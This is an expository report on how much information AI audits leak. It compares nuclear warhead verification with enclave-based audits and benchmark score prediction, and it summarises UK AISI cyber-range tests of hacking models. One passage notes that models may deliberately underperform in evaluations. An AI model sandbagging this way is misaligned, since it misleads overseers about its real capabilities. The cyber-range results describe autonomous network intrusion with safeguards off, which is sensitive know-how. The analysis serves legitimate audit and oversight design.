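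One proposed solution is an information barrier. An instrument measures properties of the warhead, such as the mass of its plutonium and the proportions of the isotopes in it, and electronics show only whether each property passes or fails. This is much like an enclave with a one-bit filter, and it has similar weaknesses. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian note in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018) that it is very hard to prove that the electronics contain no hidden functions. The list of properties may itself be secret, because it has to describe real warheads. It may also be incomplete, so that a clever fake passes every test.

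More recent research compares each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick one at random from a missile on active duty. The inspector then only has to check that the two objects match, and nobody needs to list the properties of a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues place a foil of secret composition behind the object and record the radiation that the foil gives off. The signal depends on both the object and the foil, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's composition can't work out what is in the warhead. The same foil stays in place for both objects, so matching warheads give matching signals. The method's weakness is that if the template is fake, every matching fake passes, and Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to establish that the template is genuine.

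A stronger approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that convinces someone a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a physical version using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Unobstructed, their neutron beam would produce about 1,200 bubbles in each detector. Suppose it would produce only 500 in a detector behind one part of the template, the reference object. The owner secretly exposes that detector beforehand until it holds 700 bubbles, and gives each of the others the number it needs to reach the same total. When the inspector places the detectors behind a matching object and the beam is turned on, each ends up with about 1,200. The inspector could have predicted that result without any measurement, and so learns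 only that the objects match.

A cheating owner could prepare the detectors to fit a fake, so the owner has to prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. With ten objects and a 10% chance that any mismatch goes unnoticed, a cheating owner would have at most a 19% chance of escaping one round, and further rounds would reduce that. Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. They could confirm a matching pattern and distinguish patterns that differed significantly.

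If the objects differ, the image is no longer flat and shows some of their features. The owner's secrets are therefore safe only if the owner is honest, and Philippe and colleagues think this may deter cheating.

### Measuring what an inspector learns

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) proposed comparing such methods by how much closer each one brings the inspector to the truth. The usual measure, the fall in the entropy of the inspector's beliefs, tracks how much more certain the inspector has become. It would count an inspector who became certain of a wrong answer as having learned a lot.

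Their measure looks at the probability that the inspector gives to the true value before and after a measurement. For a single object, it is

learning = log₂(probability after / probability before)

An inspector whose belief in the true value rises from 1/16 to 1/4 has learned 2 bits. One whose belief falls from 1/4 to 1/16 has learned −2 bits. Averaged over many objects and measurements, the learning has two parts:

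average learning = I(Θ; X) + D(true X ‖ expected X)

Here Θ is the secret property and X is the measurement. The first term, which Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning, is the mutual information between the two. The owner can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs. The second term, corrective learning, measures how far the inspector's expectations about the results were from the truth. It is never negative and has no general upper limit, so natural learning is only a lower limit on what the inspector learns on average.

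The result assumes that both sides understand perfectly how the instrument responds to a given warhead, and that the inspector updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The owner must also guess what the inspector believed beforehand and decide which properties are worth protecting.

Macdonald and Kemp tested the measure on 10,000 simulated warheads. Each had one secret property, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7, and the inspector took up to 100 noisy measurements of it. The new measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best guess, compared with 0.45 for the measure based on entropy. In another simulation, a secret random quantity disturbed the measurements, and the inspector's guesses settled on a value that was wrong by 9.5 on average. The new measure fell in almost all cases, while the entropy measure still showed steady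 learning. The inspector usually learned less from each new measurement, because it partly repeated earlier ones. The simulated warheads had only one property, but Macdonald and Kemp say the measure could apply to any release of private data.

A yes-or-no audit can give an observer more than one bit of information if the observer thought the result unlikely. Suppose a rival government gives a company's new model a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an expert hacking test, and the audit reports a pass. If information is measured by how improbable the rival thought the result was, the rival has learned log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, from a one-bit message. The average over both possible results is guaranteed not to exceed 1 bit only if the rival's expectations match the true odds.

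An audit normally concerns one model, and the developer may already know the result. In that case nothing varies from case to case, so natural learning, the part the developer could calculate exactly, is zero. All of the rival's learning is corrective, and to estimate it the developer has to guess what the rival believed.

### An instrument without digital parts

Both sides can trust an information barrier only if they can trust its electronics. A modern chip may contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can rule out hidden circuits. To avoid this problem, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built an instrument with no digital chips, software or memory in the measuring path (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). Its parts, such as resistors and transistors, number about 500 and are each about a centimetre in size,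 so inspectors can X-ray them or take them apart.

The instrument fires neutrons through the object and counts those that reach a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time reveals a neutron's energy. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs unusually many of the neutrons that would take about 56 microseconds to arrive. The circuit counts neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 microseconds and, in a separate run, those arriving between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium shows no such unusual absorption. The circuit blocks all other arrivals before anything can record them. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Without the second count, a cheat could imitate uranium-235 with any material that absorbs neutrons of all energies.

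Kowitt and colleagues used highly enriched uranium to represent a genuine warhead part and depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, to represent a fake. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium. The difference is six times its uncertainty, and a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in a billion tests. Two measurements of the enriched uranium on different days agreed.

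The inspector sees two counts rather than a pass or fail, and the counts depend on how much uranium-235 the object contains. Kowitt and colleagues therefore add a foil of secret thickness to keep the inspector from inferring the object's properties from the counts. An AI audit with a one-bit filter limits how much the auditor can see, as the circuit does for the inspector, but it has no equivalent of the foil.

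The experiment leaves several problems unsolved. The objects were flat plates, far simpler than a warhead, and Kowitt and colleagues didn't test fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape. Counts from the neutron source also varied by more than 15% within one day, so the main result uses only the two stable days. Someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, or with the detector and its power supply, which lie outside the circuit. To deal with tampering, the inspectors could supply ten copies of the instrument and let the owner take eight of them apart. The chance of missing a malicious substitution would then be at most 1 in 45.

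The draft design for agreements between rival states separates the powerful computers that do the analysis from small devices that control what information leaves. A large language model could not run on 500 hand-sized parts, but a device that passes one bit a week could be that simple, so both sides could inspect it. If information had no other way to leave the room, the limit would hold even if someone broke into the enclave's chips.

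### Where the comparison with AI fails

No two parties have agreed on a template for a safe model. Two warheads of the same type should match closely, but two equally dangerous models can have completely different weights, and a little extra training can make a safe model dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspections rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable for detecting harm in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when a score is perfectly verified, somebody still has to show that scoring below the limit makes a model acceptable.

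A template does work for the narrower question of whether a developer is running the model the auditor tested. In one design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the enclave computes a fingerprint of the weights and includes it in the attestation, which ties the verdict to that exact model. The verdict can take any format, including scores, so this design does not itself limit the output to yes or no.

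The warhead's owner also has a simpler problem, because only the design is secret. Both sides expect the answer "genuine", and the owner wants everyone to hear it. In an audit of dangerous abilities, the verdict itself may need to stay secret. The auditor needs to know whether a model can break into well-defended networks, but that is also what a rival government would most like to find out. Zero-knowledge methods cannot help with this, because they hide everything except whether the claim is true.

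Some claims about AI are also hard to put into such a proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants evidence that an AI-designed drug works before investing in it. Checking the claim takes a laboratory measurement as well as a calculation. Earlier research has shown that quick checking has limits when a computation relies on such outside sources, even if secrecy isn't required.

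### Fewer questions and noisier answers

The simplest defence against a threshold search is to fix all the questions before the audit starts. An auditor who picks each threshold after seeing the last answer can divide the scale into 1,024 intervals with ten questions. If the auditor must choose all ten thresholds beforehand, the scale is divided into only 11 intervals, each about 9 points wide when evenly spaced, and the answers carry at most 3.5 bits instead of 10. But fixing the questions also prevents the auditor from following up on a surprising answer, and if the developer has to approve the questions, the developer can prepare the model for them.

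A query budget limits the number of questions an auditor can ask. Rowstron's system allows 40 per session. Auditors could get around a per-session limit by opening another session or comparing notes, so the developer would need a single budget for the model, shared by all auditors. The budget also restricts what an honest auditor can find out. In Rowstron's audit of the system's own code, each of the more complicated requirements took at least five questions to settle, and half took ten, so 40 questions would cover only about four to eight of them.

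Counting questions is less useful when the auditor needs to see the model's internal activity, because a single answer can be very large. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for data from such audits to limit how much of the model anyone could extract, but the part specific to evaluations is still only a design.

The enclave could also add random noise to its answers. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough, requires that changing the protected item never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose the protected item is whether the model passed, and the enclave reports the true verdict with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A reported pass is then three times as likely if the model really passed, so ε is ln(3), or about 1.1.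 Each answer carries at most about 0.19 bits, but one verdict in four is wrong, which is far too many for a decision about safety.

Repeating the audit also weakens the protection that the noise provides. If the enclave drew new noise every week and the true answer stayed the same, the majority of a year's 52 answers would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000. The enclave could instead store its first noisy answer and repeat it, but if that answer was wrong, the auditor would get the same wrong answer every time.

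Noise distorts the score much less when it only has to hide one answer among many. A dishonest auditor could run 1,000 questions, replace one of them and run the test again, and the difference between the totals might reveal how the model handled that question. One answer changes the total by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1 is enough for an ε of 1. That noise shifts the score by about 0.1 percentage points. It would hide the model's answer to one sensitive question, but a rival state would still learn the overall score almost exactly.

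## Attestable Audits and what a published score reveals

Many audits publish a score, which gives outsiders far more information than a yes or a no. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed Attestable Audits, a protocol that lets outsiders check such a score. A user can confirm that an enclave produced the score and that the model now answering their questions is the one that was scored. These checks require the protocol to publish more than the score.

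### From weights to a public record

A large model may not fit into an enclave's memory, so the developer can first upload it to an enclave that quantizes it, storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave computes fingerprints of the full and quantized models and signs the pair. Anyone who sees the signed pair can then treat an audit of the quantized model as evidence about the full one.

The developer and the auditor then load the model and the test into a fresh enclave. These run in a sandbox, where they cannot interfere with the program that signs the result. The enclave signs a statement linking the overall result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and posts it to a public log.

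When a user later wants to use the model, another enclave fetches the signed statements from the log, and the developer loads the model into that enclave. If the model's fingerprint does not match the published one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise it answers the user's prompts and signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's fingerprint and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer from a model with a good safety score can take this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

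Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (documents to summarize) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some of which try to draw out offensive answers). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

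| Set-up | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor. Most of the expense came from doing without a graphics chip, which the prototype's type of enclave could not use. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics chip, but their own prices put it at about 48 times. The lower figure matches their run without an enclave. Enclaves that include a graphics chip, like the one in the Gemini test, avoid most of this cost.

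### What the fingerprints give away

The public log contains the score, the fingerprints and the signed statements. The enclave's software and build scripts are also public. If that software includes the code that runs the model, the public learns the model's architecture. A developer who wants to hide the architecture can upload that code privately with the weights, and the enclave will run the code in the sandbox. The auditor shows the questions and grading code only to the regulator.

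A typical fingerprint has 256 bits, far more than a score. Nobody can work out the weights from it, but anyone with a copy of a model can check whether its weights match. For example, a rival who suspects that a company's supposedly original model is a renamed free one can download the free model, compute its fingerprint and compare the two. A match would confirm the suspicion, although the company could prevent one by changing a single weight. A thief who had stolen the weights could also use the published fingerprint to prove to a buyer that the copy was genuine.

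Fingerprints also reveal when two services use the same model, which could expose a business relationship that both companies wanted to keep private. A new fingerprint for an existing service shows that the developer has changed the model, though not by how much, and a year of log entries would show how often the developer changes it. If the developer has an unreleased model audited, rivals can learn from the log entry that the model exists and is far enough along to test.

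The developer could hide some of this by attaching a secret random number to the weights before the enclave computes the fingerprint. Two services with the same weights but different random numbers would then have different fingerprints, and a thief would need the number as well as the weights to prove that the weights matched a fingerprint. Users could still check that they were talking to the audited model, because the developer would load the same number into the enclave that serves them. The protocol's published pseudocode doesn't include such a number and computes the fingerprint from the model alone. Adding the number would not hide the dates of the log entries, and a regulator would lose an easy way to find out that two companies were selling the same model.

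### How much a score out of 500 reveals

A model can answer anywhere from 0 to 500 questions correctly, so its score has 501 possible values and carries at most log₂(501), or about 9 bits. Part of that information is luck, since a different 500 questions from the same benchmark would have produced a slightly different score. For the enclave's 51.4%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) ≈ 0.044

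or about 4.4 percentage points. The model's accuracy over a very large set of such questions therefore probably lies between 47% and 56%.

The prototype's results show how imprecise a published score can be. Three runs of the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU, a spread that chance can easily account for. The uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher than the compressed model in the enclave. The margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so the gap is probably real. Part of it arose because the grading code could not read some of the compressed model's answers. Excluding those answers raises the enclave score to 57.4%. The toxicity scores of 2.4% and 2.6% differ by one answer out of 500, which is too little to distinguish the two versions.

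Suppose a reader starts out thinking that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A score out of 500 then carries about 9 bits. On average, about 3.9 of them are information about the model's true accuracy, and the other 5 or so reflect chance in which questions were drawn. A developer could therefore round the score to the nearest 5 percentage points, which leaves 21 possible values and at most 4.4 bits, and an honest reader would lose little information about the model.

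### From one score to general ability

The four bits that a published score reveals about a model's multiple-choice performance matter mainly because a rival can use them to estimate results that nobody has published. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predict the score from the difference between them:

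score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 100% in a stretched S shape. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with ability, and is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65.

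On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A rival can also use it in reverse to estimate a model's ability from its score. If an unknown model scores 51.4% on 500 questions, its ability is about 2.02, with a range of 1.96 to 2.08 from sampling error. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so this range corresponds to less than three months of progress. A score near 0 or 100% would reveal much less, because very different abilities produce similar scores there.

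To do this calculation, the rival needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For a public benchmark, it can estimate them from the scores of known models. An auditor's secret test has no published scores at first. But if the auditor runs the same test on several commercially available models and publishes their scores, anyone can use the test's fingerprint to confirm that the scores are comparable. A rival could then see where a new model falls among models it already knows.

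Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The same scores were used to estimate the models' abilities, so these percentages are weaker evidence of how well the formula would predict new scores. The estimated abilities also closely tracked a separate measurement, the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a person would need for them.

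### Predicting scores that nobody has published

An auditor limited to a small number of questions can still estimate the overall score closely. In *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 100 questions were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on all 14,000 in MMLU to within about 2 points on average. With 100 questions picked at random, the estimate for a model that gets half of them right would typically be off by about 4 points. The method applies a similar logistic formula to each question instead of to the whole benchmark, and allows for several kinds of ability. It uses earlier models' recorded answers to find the questions that best represent the rest, so a rival could not apply it to a secret test without seeing how other models had answered.

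Ordinary benchmarks can also predict results on more complicated tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One combined measure, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three measures accounted for about 97%. The researchers then used weaker models to learn how such measures relate to performance on agent tasks, which a model carries out over many steps. From GPT-4's scores on simple tests, they accurately predicted its performance on two collections of agent tasks. A developer that publishes only knowledge and programming scores may therefore reveal something about how well its model can act by itself.

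A score can also hint at how the developer built the model. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, the combined measure rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A rival that knew the scores and computing power of the older models in a family could therefore estimate how much computing power the developer used to train the newest. The estimate would be poor for a model trained by new methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no fall to fiftyfold.

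To find out how many benchmark scores are enough to predict the rest, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation wherever complete sets of scores were available. One measures general ability, and the other separates models better at long texts and coding from those better at competition mathematics and searching the web. When the researchers hid half of a model's known scores, their method predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

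The researchers also ran a test closer to what a rival would face after an audit. For each of 27 models, they revealed a few of its scores and predicted the rest from those and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement arises because the researchers counted the revealed scores as predictions with no error. Some models had only 21 to 25 scores, so revealing ten removed much of the error automatically. This hardly affects the figure for a single score, which comes closest to an audit that publishes one result.

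An error also has to be compared with what a rival could have guessed without any scores for the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos made this comparison on two other collections of public results, with half of each model's scores visible. Guessing the median score for each benchmark was off by 4.1 points on one collection and 7.0 on the other, while their method was off by 2.9 on both. A rival may care more about which of two models is better, and the predictions put 92% of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least 5 points apart.

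The methods are also becoming easier to use. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general tool for filling in incomplete tables to this problem. The tool starts from 1 to 15 scores for a new model and is not retrained. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses stored answers instead of scores, and the models need not have answered the same questions. This second method would suit a rival with an incomplete collection of old transcripts better than one with only the public log.

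### Where prediction fails

The predictions depend on having similar models to learn from. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a model's overall score on a benchmark from a small part of it, using 19 benchmarks. A simple method based on a random sample of questions was hard to beat. They concluded that prediction fails at the frontier, where a new model's abilities are unknown and where a rival would most like to use it. The results of Zeng and Papailiopoulos partly agree. With one score to go on, their typical error was 14.0 points for GPT-5 but only 4.3 for GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model released with it. With five scores, the error for GPT-5 fell to 4.7 points.

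Narrow skills are hard to predict from overall ability, even when similar models exist. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An overall ability score would be a poor guide to a skill that one developer had trained and others had neglected. If that skill were hacking or virology, a rival would learn much more from a score on a direct test than from an MMLU score.

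Safety scores vary widely in how much they reveal about ability. Of the benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared, a collection of safety tests was the hardest to predict from any other single benchmark. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, compared with a median of 0.97, although some of the higher correlations were calculated from as few as five models. But a benchmark labeled as a safety test can still mostly measure ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared common safety benchmarks with a measure of general ability based on 12 other tests. They treated MT-Bench, which rates chat answers by how well they match human preferences, as a test of alignment. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability and an equally high correlation with the computing power used in training.

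Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that new ones report the correlation. Knowing it would also help a developer decide which scores an auditor could safely publish. Otherwise, a developer that agreed to release only a safety score might be publishing a fairly good measure of how capable its model is. The toxicity test in the Cambridge prototype probably reveals little about capability, since the compressed and uncompressed models got nearly the same result on it despite their different MMLU scores.

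All of these inferences assume that the model performed as well as it could. Schnabl and colleagues mention that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations. An enclave can prove which model ran and what it scored, but not that the model couldn't have scored higher. A rival that believed a deliberately low score would become more confident in a wrong estimate, which Macdonald and Kemp's proposed measure would count as negative learning. Comparing several scores might raise suspicion, for instance if a model did very well at programming and unusually badly at hacking, but a model that had never learned to hack would show the same pattern.

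### A model on sale and a secret one

The Cambridge prototype's score revealed nothing new about Llama-3.1, because anyone could download the model and run MMLU on it. A rival could also run a public benchmark on a model that is sold with its weights kept secret, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that model's launch price, 500 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about 10 cents. If the auditor's test is private, a rival can still buy answers to similar questions. If it has already tested the model on 500 of them and the audit then publishes a score from 500 more, the rival's evidence doubles, which adds about half a bit of information.

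The rival may not need to buy anything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing scores from the results of similar models. It was off by 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and by 4.7 when the names were hidden. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5's training data included information about these systems, or even their scores. A name wouldn't help in this way with an unreleased model, because the training data wouldn't cover it.

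Suppose instead that the model is secret, and a rival state knows only that its ability lies within a one-unit range on the scale of Ho and colleagues. One unit is almost two years of progress at the rate they estimated. If the logistic formula is exactly right, a score out of 500 on the imaginary benchmark with a slope of 3 would narrow this range to less than three months and provide about 3 bits. The 9.2-point error for predictions from one score suggests that the rival's estimate of the model's other skills would be much rougher, but even a rough estimate of who is ahead could be useful.

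The developer of a secret model could ask the enclave to send the score to the regulator at once and publish it only when the model goes on sale. The enclave could put a fingerprint of the score in the log on the day of the audit, to prove later that nobody had changed the score. The enclave would have to attach a random number to the score before taking the fingerprint, because otherwise a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 501 possible scores and see which one matched. On release day, it would reveal both the score and the random number.

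## The UK cyber tests and what the choice of test reveals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and publishes many of its results. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it took part in the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2. Its tests of hacking ability rely on structured access, so its staff can study everything a model does during a test, while outsiders learn only what AISI publishes.

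The tests run on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026. The same model got stuck on Cooling Tower, a range that includes the computers controlling industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both in May.

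AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers didn't plant a way in, and they predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at the first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete successes |
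|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

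Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what the public could get them to do. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. The network lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

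### What a rival learns from a pass

AISI's report shows rivals that a general-purpose model can break into hardened networks by itself in a simulation. Before December, a government deciding whether to build such a system had to consider that the project might fail. The report doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model. That information would be much more useful to a rival that had already decided to build one.

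The report also helps a rival date the advance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed one, so OpenAI crossed this threshold between the two models. The publication date is only the latest possible date for the advance, because AISI had the models earlier. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

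A series of dated results also shows how fast models are improving. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for this measure from 8 months to 4.7. The revision raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold, which matters to a state planning how quickly it has to catch up.

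A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and the fastest cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed $429 and 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Almost any attacker who had such a model without its safeguards could therefore afford to use it. Both models had a perfect record, but the newer one needed a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money. A developer that wanted to hide how fast it was improving would have to withhold the costs and times as well as the verdict.

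Countries and companies that are behind can use the same results to measure how far behind they are. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used a lag of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

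### How difficulty sets the information in a result

A test reveals most about a model when nobody can be sure whether the model will pass. On the logistic scale of Ho and colleagues, let p be the probability that a model passes a task and *a* the slope. A small increase in ability raises p at a rate of a·p(1−p). Luck also affects the result, and its variance (the usual measure of how much luck scatters a single pass-or-fail result) is p(1−p). The information that one result carries about ability is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

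I = [a·p(1−p)]² / [p(1−p)] = a²p(1−p)

Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information, which isn't measured in bits. It determines how precisely we can estimate the model's ability from a set of results, because the typical error is about 1 divided by the square root of the total across those results.

I is 0.25a² for a task that the model passes half the time and 0.0099a², about 25 times less, for one it passes 99% of the time. Suppose the slope is 3 and an auditor uses ten tasks. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each task, the typical error in its estimated ability is about 0.2 units. If the chance is 99%, the error is about 1.1 units, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on that scale.

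In the second case the model will usually pass all ten, so the auditor learns only a lower limit on its success rate, as with the Zero Energy results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate is therefore probably higher, but the auditor can't tell whether it is 85% or 99.99%. A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts, such as Mythos Preview's in April, is also imprecise, since any rate from about 7% to 65% fits it. But it gives an upper limit as well as a lower one.

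Twelve runs on one network also provide less evidence than twelve different tests would, because anything unusual about the network affects every run. Because of the configuration error, for example, AISI can't tell from these runs whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and a larger budget or a human helper might have improved their results.

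GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much the choice of range matters. The model nearly completed The Last Ones in an AISI comparison described by The Decoder, a technology news site, so that range could not have shown much difference between Sol and Astra. On Zero Energy, however, one of the two models failed every time and the other always succeeded.

The security company Irregular found the same effect when it tested skills separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but these tasks were too easy to show how much the model had improved. On evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Tasks with success rates near 50% are about the most informative, so the near-tie is good evidence that the newer model had hardly improved at this skill. An attacker could also use the result to see where the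 model most needed human help.

An auditor can limit what an audit reveals by choosing how difficult the tasks are. Suppose a regulator only needs to know whether a model exceeds some limit. If the auditor sets the difficulty at that limit, the result will be precise for models close to it. If a model is far above the limit, the regulator and any rival will learn that it exceeds the limit but little about by how much. A developer with a very strong secret model might therefore prefer an easier test, as long as passing it triggers the safeguards the regulator wants. The regulator would then have no measure of how much danger those safeguards had to contain.

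### Public, secret and adaptive tests

A fixed public test makes scores easy to compare, but it becomes less informative over time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary. The new tasks may be harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, a rival would learn far more about the model from the 39.0% score than from the 100% score.

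*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI's staff began by adapting public hacking puzzles, then built their own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and included little of the monitoring that defenders use. A secret range is harder to train on, but AISI's published results for known models still give a rival a basis for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, so a rival that can use Sol knows roughly how strong a model can be and still fail.

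Even secret tests become too easy. By May, The Decoder reports, the best models had become too capable for the cyber ranges AISI was then using, and Zero Energy was solved the first time it was used. Once every leading model passes a test, its results no longer show which model is best, even if the test stays secret.

In an adaptive test, the auditor picks a harder task after each pass and an easier one after each failure. This keeps the tasks near the difficulty at which the model passes half the time. With a slope of 3, about 45 such tasks would bring the typical error down to 0.1 units. An auditor who used only tasks that the model passed 99% of the time would need more than 1,100. Adaptive testing therefore lets an honest auditor use few tasks, and for a dishonest one it's as efficient as the threshold search in a series of yes-or-no questions.

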